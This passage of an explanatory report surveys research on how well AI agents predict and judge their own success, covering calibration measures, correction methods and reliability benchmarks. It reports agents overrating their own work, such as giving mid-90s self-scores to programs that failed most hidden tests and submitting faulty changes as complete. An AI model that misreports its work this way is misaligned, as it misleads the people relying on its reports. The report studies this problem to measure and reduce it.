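The three models also agreed less often when given the bug-finding prompt. Before the work, all three made the same prediction, success or failure, for 87% of tasks, and only 13% of these shared predictions were correct. With the bug-finding prompt, they agreed on 44% of tasks, and 38% of the shared predictions were correct. Agreement was therefore poor evidence that a prediction was correct in both cases, though it was better evidence with the bug-finding prompt.

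### How much of the gap comes from hard tasks

SWE-bench Pro is difficult, and a model that tends to give high estimates whatever the task looks more overconfident the more often it fails. Gemini's gap was the largest of the three partly because its success rate was the lowest.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine programming contracts. A model that accepted a contract gained $1 if its code worked and lost $1 if it didn't, and it could see how its earlier contracts had turned out. The contracts were selected so that each model had an even chance of being able to do the next one, which left as much room for underconfidence as for overconfidence. Over 512 such series, every model predicted a success rate above 50%, even after repeated failures.

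Some of the models changed their behavior with experience. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came to accept only about half of the contracts and made a growing profit, while GPT-4.1 barely changed and roughly broke even. Sonnet's profit came mostly from accepting fewer contracts, since it did not get better at predicting which ones it could complete.

In the same experiment, Barkan and colleagues found that a model's stated probabilities strongly predicted which contracts it would accept, and that its decisions were roughly rational given those probabilities. The estimates therefore seem to reflect something that also guides the models' choices, rather than being made up to satisfy the prompt. They still depend on the prompt's wording. In Kaddour's experiment, the instruction to look for bugs moved the estimates for the same patches by more than 10 points.

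In a simpler experiment, Barkan and colleagues asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting them. All the models were overconfident, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and better at making this distinction than weaker ones, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. The models had to answer without reasoning first, because a reasoning model could have solved the task before giving its prediction. This makes the comparison cleaner but less like the way people use these models now.

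A test suite may also reject correct work, for example because it checks for behaviour that the task description never mentioned. A model that was right to be confident would then look overconfident. But to explain the whole gap between confidence and success after the work in Kaddour's experiment, the tests would have had to reject correct patches in 38 of GPT's 65 failures, 55 of Gemini's 78 and 34 of Claude's 73, which seems unlikely. A smaller number of such errors could still lower the AUROC somewhat, because correct patches with high estimates would count as failures.

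### Forecasts over long runs

A forecast made after each step shows whether an agent learns anything about its chances as it works. Barkan and colleagues tested this on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an easier set of software repairs than SWE-bench Pro. They asked ten OpenAI and Claude models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for a new estimate of their chance of success after every tool call, up to 70 calls, and a final one after submitting an answer.

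Most of the forecasts didn't improve, though the researchers had expected them to. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became substantially less overconfident. Four of the ten models separated successes from failures significantly better in their final estimate than in their first. The Sonnet models got better at this early on and then got worse. They quickly became confident on tasks they went on to solve, but their confidence on the other tasks slowly caught up. Several of them recovered some of the loss when they reviewed the submitted answer. Models that reason before answering did no better than those that don't.

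Confidence rose during these runs but fell in Kaddour's, perhaps because the experiments differed in which agent they asked and how. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a second copy of the agent to assess the run and told it to consider whether there were signs of confusion.

Lin and colleagues also asked whether an agent's forecasts contain more information than the number of steps taken so far. They recorded the agent's stated chance of final success after each step and compared it with the run's final result. They then computed ECE over all these pairs together, a measure they call trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE). For comparison, they fitted a simple formula that predicts success from the step number alone.

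They used two benchmarks. HotpotQA contains questions that require facts from more than one article, and ALFWorld simulates household tasks. The agent could take at most six steps in HotpotQA and 50 in ALFWorld. The table shows stated confidence minus actual success in percentage points, so positive numbers mean overconfidence. For ALFWorld, "early" and "late" mean the first ten and last ten of the 50 steps.

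| Model | Task | Success rate | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | HotpotQA | 66% | −10 | +29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | HotpotQA | 72% | +25 | +61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | ALFWorld | 51% | −12 | +42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ALFWorld | 32% | +30 | +83 |

In every case the forecasts were much too high late in the run. Part of the reason is that easy tasks finish early, so mostly hard ones remain. In ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B took about 16 steps on average for the easiest type of task and succeeded 97% of the time. For the hardest type, it took about 46 steps and succeeded 13.5% of the time. An agent still working at step 45 should therefore forecast a low chance of success simply because it hasn't finished, but these agents didn't lower their forecasts nearly enough.

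The formula based on the step number uses this information, which explains why it did so well on ALFWorld. Its AUROC was 0.755 for the Qwen runs, against 0.533 for the agent's stated confidence, and it was also better calibrated. For Llama, the figures were 0.768 and 0.293. An AUROC well below 0.5 means that Llama tended to give higher estimates during runs that failed than during runs that succeeded, so trusting its confidence would have been worse than ignoring it.

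On HotpotQA, by contrast, Gemini's stated confidence ranked the runs better than the step number did. Gemini needed only 2.7 steps on average, so the step number carried almost no information (AUROC 0.495). The stated confidence was still far less well calibrated than the formula. For Qwen2.5-32B on the same questions, neither signal was clearly better at ranking. The agents' stated confidence therefore added information in some settings but not in others, and an organisation would have to measure this on its own tasks.

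*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* reports an example of the same problem on ALFWorld. An untrained Qwen2.5-7B agent had an AUROC of 0.784 when the forecasts from all steps were pooled. But before its first step it had forecast exactly 50% on all 64 tasks, so those forecasts could not separate successes from failures. The paper recommends also comparing forecasts made at the first step, where the step number can't help because it is the same for every run.

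A single average over all steps can also hide the overconfidence at late steps. Qwen2.5-32B had a moderate-looking TC-ECE of 0.125 on HotpotQA, but its forecasts were 17 points too low at step 1 and 32 points too high at step 6. When Lin and colleagues fitted one correction to all steps together, TC-ECE fell to 0.028, but the error at late steps stayed almost the same. A similar correction for Llama on ALFWorld brought TC-ECE below 0.001, but only by moving nearly every forecast to about 11%, the average success rate over all checkpoints. The forecasts were then as uninformative as those of the relabelled Agent A.

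In the ALFWorld runs, confidence in single actions was too low on average at all 50 steps, even where the forecast for the whole task was far too high. Qwen3.5-9B was still confident in some of its mistakes. When it made its first error, typically about a third of the way through, its stated confidence in that action averaged 86%. Only 10% of the runs that contained an error succeeded. In most runs with an error, the agent got back to where it had been before the error, but it usually ran out of steps before it could finish.

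The evidence on long runs comes from two fairly small open-weight models in one simulated environment. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the only leading commercial model in these tests, did only the short task, and its late figure is based on 13 forecasts. Its early figure is more reliable and is relevant to the objection about hard tasks. Gemini's success rate was 72%, so its overconfidence could hardly exceed 28 points, and it was 25.

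### Search results and error messages

An agent's tools may also affect its confidence. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, distinguish evidence tools from verification tools. Evidence tools, such as web search, return information that may be wrong or irrelevant. Verification tools, such as a code interpreter, run an operation and return its result. They tested both classes with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, in three set-ups: without tools, with a prompt that allowed tools, and after training to use them.

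The measure was the mean confidence on questions that the model got wrong in all three set-ups, so lower is better. The table compares the model without tools to the model after training with them. Natural Questions contains factual questions, and the last three rows are collections of mathematics problems.

| Task | Tool | Accuracy | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 15.5% → 43.1% | 88% → 95% |
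| HotpotQA | Search | 18.7% → 27.4% | 86% → 97% |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 12.2% → 18.2% | 97% → 87% |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 15.7% → 19.8% | 97% → 88% |
| MATH-500 | Code | 63.4% → 77.0% | 97% → 89% |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while the code interpreter made it less confident in them. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the feedback each tool gives. Faulty code often produces an error message, which gives the model a reason to doubt its answer. A search nearly always returns something, and a page that shares words with the question can look like support even if it doesn't contain the answer. The model may also treat the act of searching as evidence that its answer is well researched.

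This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The search tasks were factual questions and the code tasks were mathematics, so the subject changed along with the tool. The improvement with code was also modest in absolute terms, because 87% confidence in wrong answers still gives users very little warning.

The table's measure leaves out every question that any of the set-ups got right, so it does not show that search increased overconfidence overall. On Natural Questions, the model without tools was right 15.5% of the time. If its confidence on all questions was about 88%, as it was on the wrong answers in the table, it was overconfident by about 72 percentage points. After training with search, its ECE was 0.528, so its overconfidence was at most 53 points. On HotpotQA, the same estimate gives about 67 points without tools, and the ECE after training with search was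 0.699. With search, the model apparently gave fewer wrong answers but stated them with more confidence. Whether that is an improvement depends on how easily the user can catch the errors.

As a remedy, Xuan and colleagues trained models with rewards for both correct answers and honest confidence. Correct answers earned at least 1 point and wrong answers at most 0, with higher confidence raising the reward for correct answers and lowering it for wrong ones. On Natural Questions, this reduced the search agent's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.528 to 0.303 without reducing its accuracy. An alternative reward without the guaranteed gap between correct and wrong answers reduced the ECE to 0.091, but accuracy fell by about half, to 22.3%. All the models had between 3 and 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and it isn't known whether larger ones would respond to tools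 or training the same way.

### Models released in 2026

Tests on newer models seldom ask for a probability of success, but some ask for related judgements. In a preliminary study in *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), agents rebuilt computer programs from a working copy and its documentation, then scored their own work from 0 to 100. The real score was the percentage of hidden tests passed. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 averaged 65% and 61%, and overrated themselves by about 20 points, giving high scores even to failed work.

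In a later round, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 82% on the tests and again mostly overrated itself, giving scores in the mid-90s to several programs that had passed fewer than half of the tests. Claude Opus 5 mostly underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points. It averaged 96.8% on the tests, which left almost no room to overrate itself, so this is weak evidence that it judges its work more modestly. It gave 86 to two programs that had scored 99.5% and 96.7%. On one very hard program, both models rated their work at around 70, when the real scores were 7% and 14.5%. These results would fit a model that usually gives itself a fairly high mark and adjusts it too little. The prompts also differed between the rounds. The earlier one told agents to base the score on their "own sense of effort", which is a poor guide to whether a program works.

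*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten coding agents, including some built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, without asking them for a numerical estimate of their success. Each agent received 20 successive requests to change a program and submitted each change when it considered the request fulfilled. Hidden tests then checked the result, but the agent never learned the outcome and had to build the next change on whatever code it had left. The agents completed between 66% and 84% of the requests. If each submission counts as a claim of success, the agents were overconfident by 16 to 34 percentage points.

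As with the harder benchmarks, this figure depends on the conditions. When the agents received single requests on sound code, they completed about 95% on average, so by the same reading they were overconfident by only 5 points. Requests that followed an undetected mistake failed about twice as often as the others. Cuadron and Gupta also guarded against unfair tests by requiring the original developers' code to pass every test and having models from three families check each description against the tests until all the models accepted it.

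The agents usually tested their changes before submitting them, but passing their own tests barely reduced the chance of a mistake. This makes it less likely that verification tools will prevent overconfidence. A code interpreter shows whether a test passes, but if the agent misunderstood the request, its tests may contain the same misunderstanding as its code.

In a separate experiment, five models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, judged whether finished code was correct without being told who had written it. They were right 53% of the time, which is hardly better than guessing and similar to the results of the older models that reviewed patches for Kaddour and colleagues. Yes-or-no verdicts can't be checked for calibration, but they do show whether a reviewer can tell good work from bad. Even when Cuadron and Gupta told agents that a change had failed, without saying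 why, and let them try once more, the agents repaired only between a tenth and a third of the failures.

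## Experiments that try to correct agents' confidence

An overconfident agent can still be useful if its owner can use its confidence to decide which results to check. The owner sets a confidence threshold, accepts the agent's work above it, and gives the rest to a person. Researchers call this selective execution, or selective prediction when the model only gives answers. Coverage is the share of tasks left to the agent, and risk is the share of those tasks that it gets wrong. Agent B from the first section, for example, has 50% coverage and 30% risk if its owner accepts only the high-confidence results, and 100% coverage and 60% risk if the owner accepts everything. Plotting these pairs for every possible threshold gives the risk-coverage curve.

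*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow's 1970 work on when a classifier should reject a case, given the costs of errors and rejections. When confidence ranks answers well, a small loss of coverage can remove most of the errors. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), a model got 7.3% of 1,218 answers wrong. The error rate was 2.6% among the 80% of answers with the highest confidence, and the top 35% contained no errors. But these were single answers, and the agents in the previous section were much worse at ranking their work. The curve also doesn't show what happens after the handover, so *READY or Not* (2026), which uses it to assess agents in companies, also models the results of the human review.

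### Rescaling stated confidence

Platt scaling, the method that Kaddour and colleagues applied to GPT's estimates, fits a curve with two parameters to past results:

ĉ = σ(a · logit(c) + b)

Here c is the stated confidence and ĉ the corrected one. The function logit(c) = ln(c / (1 − c)) turns a probability into a number of any size, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns it back. The parameter a stretches or shrinks the differences between the agent's confidence figures, and b moves all the figures up or down. Suppose an agent succeeds on 50% of the tasks where it states 90% confidence and on 30% of those where it states 70%. The fitted values are then a = 0.63 and b = −1.38, and a stated confidence of 80% on a new task is corrected to about 38%.

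Platt scaling keeps the tasks in the same order, so a threshold of 50% on the new scale selects the same tasks as a threshold of 90% on the old one. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, proves that any strictly increasing rescaling leaves both the AUROC and the risk-coverage curve unchanged. Platt scaling therefore makes the numbers usable as probabilities, which helps an owner set a threshold based on the cost of errors, but it doesn't help the owner find more errors.

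Shen tested this on eleven open-weight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using two sets of multiple-choice questions and fitting the curve to 200 graded questions from each. Gemma3-1B was right on 25.5% of the science questions, and Platt scaling reduced its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.687 to 0.030. Temperature scaling, a common alternative without b, reduced it only to 0.262. It can move confidence towards 50% but not past it, so it can't correct a model that always claims more than 50% confidence and is usually wrong. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) also found temperature scaling generally ineffective, while two more flexible methods did about as well as Platt scaling.

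The AUROC in Shen's experiment ranged from 0.468 to 0.655. Gemma3-12B answered 89.2% of the science questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.051 after rescaling, but its AUROC was 0.509, so a person who checked its least confident answers would have found hardly more errors than by checking at random. Shen also tested when a model could safely answer alone, requiring 95% certainty that the error rate above some confidence threshold was at most 20%. Only three of the 22 combinations of model and question set passed, and none did when the limit was 10%. Small samples are part of the reason. A model that makes 16 errors in 200 answers, or 8%, could have a true error rate of about 12%.

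### Predicting success from the whole run

A better ranking requires information that the stated figure doesn't contain. Holistic Trajectory Calibration, which *Agentic Confidence Calibration* introduced in January 2026, takes it from the token probabilities of a finished run. A program turns these into 48 features, which fall into four groups:

- how confidence changes from step to step
- how steady it is within a step
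- what it looks like in the first and last steps
- how many steps the run has and how much text each contains

A logistic regression then multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. This is Platt scaling with 48 inputs instead of one. A reduced version drops the features that contribute little and keeps an average of 5 to 23, depending on the task.

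The weights come from about 500 graded runs for each of seven sets of questions and 165 for GAIA, a benchmark of longer tasks for general assistants. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the runs and agreed with human experts on 90% to 95% of a checked sample, so some labels were probably wrong. The table compares the reduced version with the agent's stated confidence and with the average token probability in the last step. SimpleQA has short factual questions, GPQA has graduate-level science questions, and HLE has very hard problems from many fields.

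| Task set | ECE, stated | ECE, whole run | AUROC, stated | AUROC, last step | AUROC, whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.699 | 0.752 |
| GPQA | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.614 | 0.706 |
| HLE | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.604 | 0.644 |

On SimpleQA and GPQA, the method improved the ranking (AUROC) by about 0.1 over stated confidence. On HLE, it produced by far the largest fall in ECE but the smallest gain in AUROC, which could be due to chance. The Brier scores imply that the agent solved only about a tenth of the HLE problems, so learning to expect failure would account for most of the fall in ECE. The comparison also used a weak baseline. The paper applied temperature scaling to the last-step probabilities and got an ECE of 0.436, close to the lowest possible for a method that can't reduce confidence below 50%. Platt scaling would probably have done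 much better.

Which features matter depends on the task. Across 40 fits, a feature of the first or last step most often had the largest weight. Such features dominated on GPQA, while the weights were more evenly spread on SimpleQA. When runs from seven task sets were pooled, all 48 features together had an AUROC of 0.843, and the five that describe only the length of the run and its steps reached 0.783. Both values are probably inflated, because a score can do well on pooled runs by separating easy task sets from hard ones. Within single task sets, the reduced version's AUROC lay between 0.64 and 0.82.

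An organisation that starts a pilot without 500 graded runs may need a calibrator fitted elsewhere, and these transferred with mixed results. One fitted to SimpleQA did as well on HotpotQA as one fitted to HotpotQA. On GPQA, its AUROC was 0.629 and its ECE was 0.304, compared with 0.706 and 0.102 for a calibrator fitted to GPQA. A calibrator fitted to MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, had an AUROC of 0.645 on HLE, the same as with direct fitting, but its ECE was 0.504 instead of 0.031. It ranked runs equally well, but its general level of confidence was far too high for such hard problems. A small number of local graded results might be enough to correct that level.

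The paper also fitted a general calibrator to all seven question sets and applied it to GAIA. Its ECE was better than that of a calibrator fitted to GAIA (0.118 against 0.142), but its AUROC was worse (0.647 against 0.686). With 165 tasks, neither difference is very reliable. The general calibrator clearly improved on the uncorrected last-step probabilities, which had an ECE of 0.382.

*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) later tested the method on interactive programming tasks in Bash, SQL and Python, using three open-weight models of 6.7 to 14 billion parameters. It compared the method with a single token-probability score rescaled to fit past results. The trajectory features gave a higher AUROC in all nine combinations of model and task (0.575 to 0.800, against 0.454 to 0.702), but a lower ECE in only four. This is good evidence that the course of a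 run contains information about success, and that rescaling alone can provide much of the improvement in calibration.

Mammen and colleagues got still better rankings from the models' internal activations, the numbers that a model computes between reading a text and writing the next token. In every combination, the best AUROC and Brier score came from either a classifier that read the activations at each action or one that tracked how they changed during the run. Both classifiers need access to the model's internals, which commercial providers don't normally give customers. Holistic Trajectory Calibration needs only token probabilities, but many newer reasoning models don't return them. Its tests included GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which were once leading models but are now well behind.

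### Training on outcomes

Developers can train an agent to state its confidence more accurately, instead of correcting it afterwards. Xuan and colleagues rewarded honest confidence in a final answer. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, an October 2026 paper, applies a similar reward to every step of a long task, scoring each of the agent's forecasts against the result of the whole run.

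The labels come from repetition. The agent attempts each training task six times, and at every step it writes its next action and its confidence that the run will succeed. When a run ends, its result, Y = 1 or Y = 0, becomes the label for all its steps. Training then compares the six attempts with their average and reinforces what the better ones did. The reward for a stated confidence of c is

r = 1 − (c − Y)²

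This is 1 minus the Brier score, so the agent again does best by honestly stating its chance of success. If that chance is 20%, reporting 20% earns 0.2 × 0.36 + 0.8 × 0.96 = 0.84 on average, while reporting 50% earns 0.75. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

All four versions of the reward in the live experiments also contained a small term to stop confidence from collapsing to 0% or 100%, or to spread it out, which weakens the guarantee. With the simplest of these terms, an agent with a true chance of 20% maximizes its reward by reporting about 29%. By the same arithmetic, this version should be about 13 points overconfident over all steps. Its measured ECE was 0.115, so the extra term may explain most of the remaining error.

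The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's results on the household tasks in ALFWorld. The last column gives the score a forecaster would get by always predicting the average success rate.

| Measure | Before training | After training (four versions) | Constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, all steps | 0.419 | 0.053–0.115 | 0 |
| Brier, all steps | 0.250 | 0.044–0.054 | 0.054 |
| Brier, first three steps | 0.229 | 0.137–0.157 | 0.161 |
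| AUROC, first three steps | 0.689 | 0.737–0.790 | 0.50 |

ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 mostly because mean confidence dropped from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%, closer to the actual success rate. About 20% of runs succeeded, but failed runs last longer, so only 5.7% of all steps belonged to a successful run. The paper acknowledges that much of the improvement comes from learning this base rate. Over all steps, the least successful version had the same Brier score as the constant forecast.

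Training also moderately improved how well the agent's confidence separated successful runs from failed ones. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, 49% belonged to successful runs before training and between 56% and 66% did afterwards. Training that rewarded only the correct format for the confidence figure did not produce this gain. The agent's success rate at the tasks stayed about the same.

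To find out what the agent had learned to distinguish, the paper then calculates one AUROC between tasks and another among attempts at the same task, because the two can differ. Suppose an agent succeeds in five of six attempts at an easy task and one of six at a hard one. If it always reports 83% confidence on the easy task and 17% on the hard one, it ranks most successes above most failures, but it gives no warning of the one easy attempt that will fail.

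In ALFWorld, training mainly helped the agent judge which tasks it would fail, rather than which attempts at a task. The AUROC between tasks rose from 0.825 to between 0.848 and 0.897, though only one of the four increases was statistically significant. Among attempts at the same task, the AUROC was 0.606 before training and between 0.585 and 0.661 after, with no significant change. The training method makes this result likely, because when all six attempts at a task fail, every step gets the same label, and the reward lowers the agent's confidence in the task whatever it did on each attempt. The agent can learn to tell successful attempts from failed ones only on tasks with mixed results. The test could also have missed a small improvement within tasks, because each version had at most 20 test tasks with mixed results.

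This kind of forecast could help an owner decide which tasks to give the agent, but it is little use for stopping a run that has gone wrong. Even for choosing tasks, the benefit in ALFWorld was small. If the agent attempted only the half of the tasks with the highest early confidence, it succeeded on 36.2% of them before training and on 34.9% to 36.2% after. The untrained agent already ranked tasks well once it had received some feedback. Training mostly helped it rank them earlier, at the first step, where the AUROC rose from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700.

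Results elsewhere were mixed. In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, training improved the ranking of attempts at the same task during the first three steps, but the effect faded later in the run. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the live agent succeeded too rarely to support a conclusion. A separate experiment trained the model on recorded runs and raised the AUROC to 0.681 in ALFWorld and 0.722 in TextWorld, but a formula based only on step number and output length reached 0.787 and 0.855. The only other model in the live tests was Qwen2.5-14B, which improved slightly in ALFWorld. These experiments do not show that the method works on a frontier model or on real work.

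### Asking the user

Customers who can't retrain a model or read its activations can still change its prompt, as Kaddour and colleagues did when they told reviewers to look for bugs. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, from June 2026, uses a prompt to separate two reasons for doubt. At each step, the agent gives one score for its confidence that the next action is good and another for how incomplete the user's request is. The second score is 0 if the request allows only one interpretation, 0.5 if the user probably has an unstated preference, and 1 if essential details are missing. At 0.5 or above, the agent has to ask the user to clarify before going on.

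The experiment removed details from half of the tasks in WebShop and ALFWorld, such as the colour of a shirt or the place where an object should go. If the agent asked about one of these tasks, it received the full request. The experiment tested five models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The two baseline prompts also let the agent ask questions but asked for only a single confidence figure. One of them kept earlier figures in the agent's history.

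The measure was F1, which combines the share of the agent's questions that were justified with the share of incomplete requests that it asked about. In ALFWorld, GPT-5.1 scored 0.638 with the new prompt, against 0.367 and 0.538 with the baselines. It asked a question on 48% of the incomplete requests, and 94% of its questions were justified. In WebShop it scored only 0.151 and asked about one incomplete request in ten. GLM-4.7 scored 0.756 there, against 0.405 and 0.355 with the baselines.

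An agent that asked about every task would get an F1 score of 0.67, because half of the requests were incomplete. The five models averaged 0.68 in ALFWorld and 0.455 in WebShop. Constant asking gets a relatively high F1 score, though, even though it is the right decision on only 50% of tasks. All five models decided correctly whether to ask more often than that in ALFWorld (62% to 76% of tasks), but only two did in WebShop. The separate figure therefore distinguishes incomplete requests from complete ones in some settings, which a rescaled confidence figure could not do.

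Asking well also doesn't guarantee that an agent will complete more tasks. DeepSeek succeeded in 23% of the modified ALFWorld tasks with the new prompt and at least 54% with the baselines. Averaged over all models and benchmarks, success fell from 28.6% with the simplest prompt to 27.0% with the new one. The paper attributes this drop to the agent's extra reasoning about its own uncertainty, but a difference this small may well be due to chance.

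The confidence figures in this experiment can help to rank runs but are too high to serve as probabilities, even with the new prompt. GPT-5.1's ECE was between 0.24 and 0.66 across all three prompts and five benchmarks. The ranking also partly reflects the number of steps in each run. In ALFWorld, the new prompt's step figures, combined by their geometric mean, had an AUROC of 0.900, while a score that only ranked shorter runs higher reached 0.991. In WebShop, the confidence figures did slightly better than the step count, at 0.879 against 0.835. On REAL, which uses working copies of 11 websites and is the closest of these benchmarks to ordinary office tasks, they reached 0.657 against 0.514.

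## Benchmarks that run the same agent many times

Most of the experiments so far gave an agent one attempt at each task, which shows whether it succeeded but not whether it would succeed again. Two agents can have the same accuracy but fail in different ways. Suppose agents C and D attempt every task five times and both have an accuracy of 80%. Agent C solves the same 80% of the tasks each time and never solves the others, while agent D solves every task in four of its five attempts.

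### What one accuracy figure hides

Two measures bring out the difference. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If the attempts at a task are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

A benchmark averages these values over its tasks. pass@k suits work where someone can check several attempts and keep a good one, such as code that comes with tests. pass^k suits customer service, where everyone who makes the same request should get the same treatment. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. Advani used tasks from its successor, tau2-bench.

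Rabanser and colleagues use a third measure, outcome consistency, which also counts repeated failure as consistent. If there are T tasks, and p̂ₜ is the share of attempts at task t that succeed, it is

C = (1/T) · Σₜ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

A task contributes 1 if all its attempts end the same way and 0 if exactly half of them succeed.

| Agent | Accuracy | pass@5 | pass^5 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
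| C: always the same 80% of tasks | 80% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 |
| D: every task four times in five | 80% | over 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

Agent C is easier to manage, because its owner can find out which tasks it fails and give those to staff. Agent D can be the better choice for answering questions, because its owner can run it five times and take the most common answer, which will be right at least 94% of the time. The same procedure leaves Agent C at 80%. Owners can't use this procedure for real actions such as refunds or bookings.

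Outcome consistency also depends on accuracy. The mean of a set of squares is never smaller than the square of their mean, so an agent with accuracy A scores at least (2A − 1)². Agent D has the lowest possible score for an accuracy of 80%, while an agent with an accuracy of 13% can't score below 0.55. Running fewer attempts also raises the score on average. An agent with an even chance of success on every task should score 0, but it averages 0.20 with five attempts and 0.33 with three, because luck moves the observed success rates away from one half.

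### Twelve measures of reliability

To decide what else to measure, Rabanser and colleagues looked at how engineers assess reliability in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and rail signalling. They chose four dimensions and defined twelve metrics for them. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | (2p̂ₜ − 1)², averaged over tasks |
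| Consistency | Choice of actions | How similar the mix of action types is between runs |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 − (edits needed to turn one run's actions into another's ÷ length of the longer run) |
| Consistency | Resources | exp(−v), where v is the average of standard deviation ÷ mean for cost, time and similar quantities |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with tool errors ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 |
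| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy with changed data formats ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 |
| Robustness | Prompt | Accuracy with paraphrased instructions ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − ECE |
| Predictability | Discrimination | AUROC |
| Predictability | Brier | 1 − Brier score |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of runs without a rule violation |
| Safety | Harm | 1 − average severity of the violations |

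The overall reliability score is the mean of consistency, predictability and robustness. Within consistency, the two action metrics together have the same weight as outcome or resources. Predictability uses only the Brier metric. Safety is scored separately as 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm). Rabanser and colleagues keep it out of the overall mean because including it could make an agent look safe even if it behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1%.

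The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) to Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026). They used 165 questions from GAIA, which require web browsing, working with files and several steps of reasoning, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. Each agent was to attempt every task five times. Where possible, the researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choices, to zero. At that setting, variation between runs comes from other sources, such as rounding differences in the hardware. Agents that run at a higher temperature may be less consistent than these results suggest.

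Further runs changed the conditions. In one test, GPT-4o rewrote the instructions in the style of hurried users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Another renamed data fields and changed date formats. In a third, a program interfered with 20% of tool calls, for example by simulating a timeout. But the published code shows that this program retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of success. All three retries fail in about one case in ten, so the agent receives an error on only about 2% of its calls. This may partly explain why most models scored close to 1 on fault robustness.

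### Small gains over two years

Accuracy rose steadily over the 26 months between the first and last models, but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the research team's public dashboard, overall scores range from 0.69 to 0.87.

That range is narrow partly because of how the score works. Claude 3 Haiku, the lowest-scoring agent, completes only 17% of the tasks but still gets 0.69, because it fails consistently and because tool errors or paraphrases can't make it fail much more often. A gain of 0.1 on this scale is therefore hard to compare with a 10-point gain in accuracy, and the separate metrics are more informative.

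The next table compares GPT-5.2 (December 2025) with GPT-5.5 (April 2026). The τ-bench figures come from Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, and the GAIA figures come from the university's *Benchmark* page for that test.

| Measure | τ-bench, GPT-5.2 | τ-bench, GPT-5.5 | GAIA, GPT-5.2 | GAIA, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% | 33.2% | 62.8% |
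| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Prompt robustness | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| ECE | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| AUROC | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

GPT-5.5 is nearly twice as accurate as GPT-5.2 on GAIA, but its outcome consistency is almost the same. Each task can lower the consistency score by at most its own share, so GPT-5.5's score of 0.60 means that it succeeded in some runs and failed in others on at least 40% of the tasks. A user who saw it solve one of these tasks could not count on it to do so again.

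On τ-bench the change looks just as small, but here outcome consistency hides an improvement. The dashboard's figures for both models fit three attempts per task, not the five that the paper describes. With three attempts, a score of 0.80 means GPT-5.2 had mixed results on six of the 26 tasks, and 0.83 means GPT-5.5 had them on five. Together with the accuracy figures, these counts imply that GPT-5.2 solved 12 or 13 tasks every time and GPT-5.5 solved 18 or 19. So pass^3 rose from just under 50% to about 70%, roughly as much as accuracy did. Outcome consistency barely moved because it gives the same credit for a task the agent always fails as for one it always solves.

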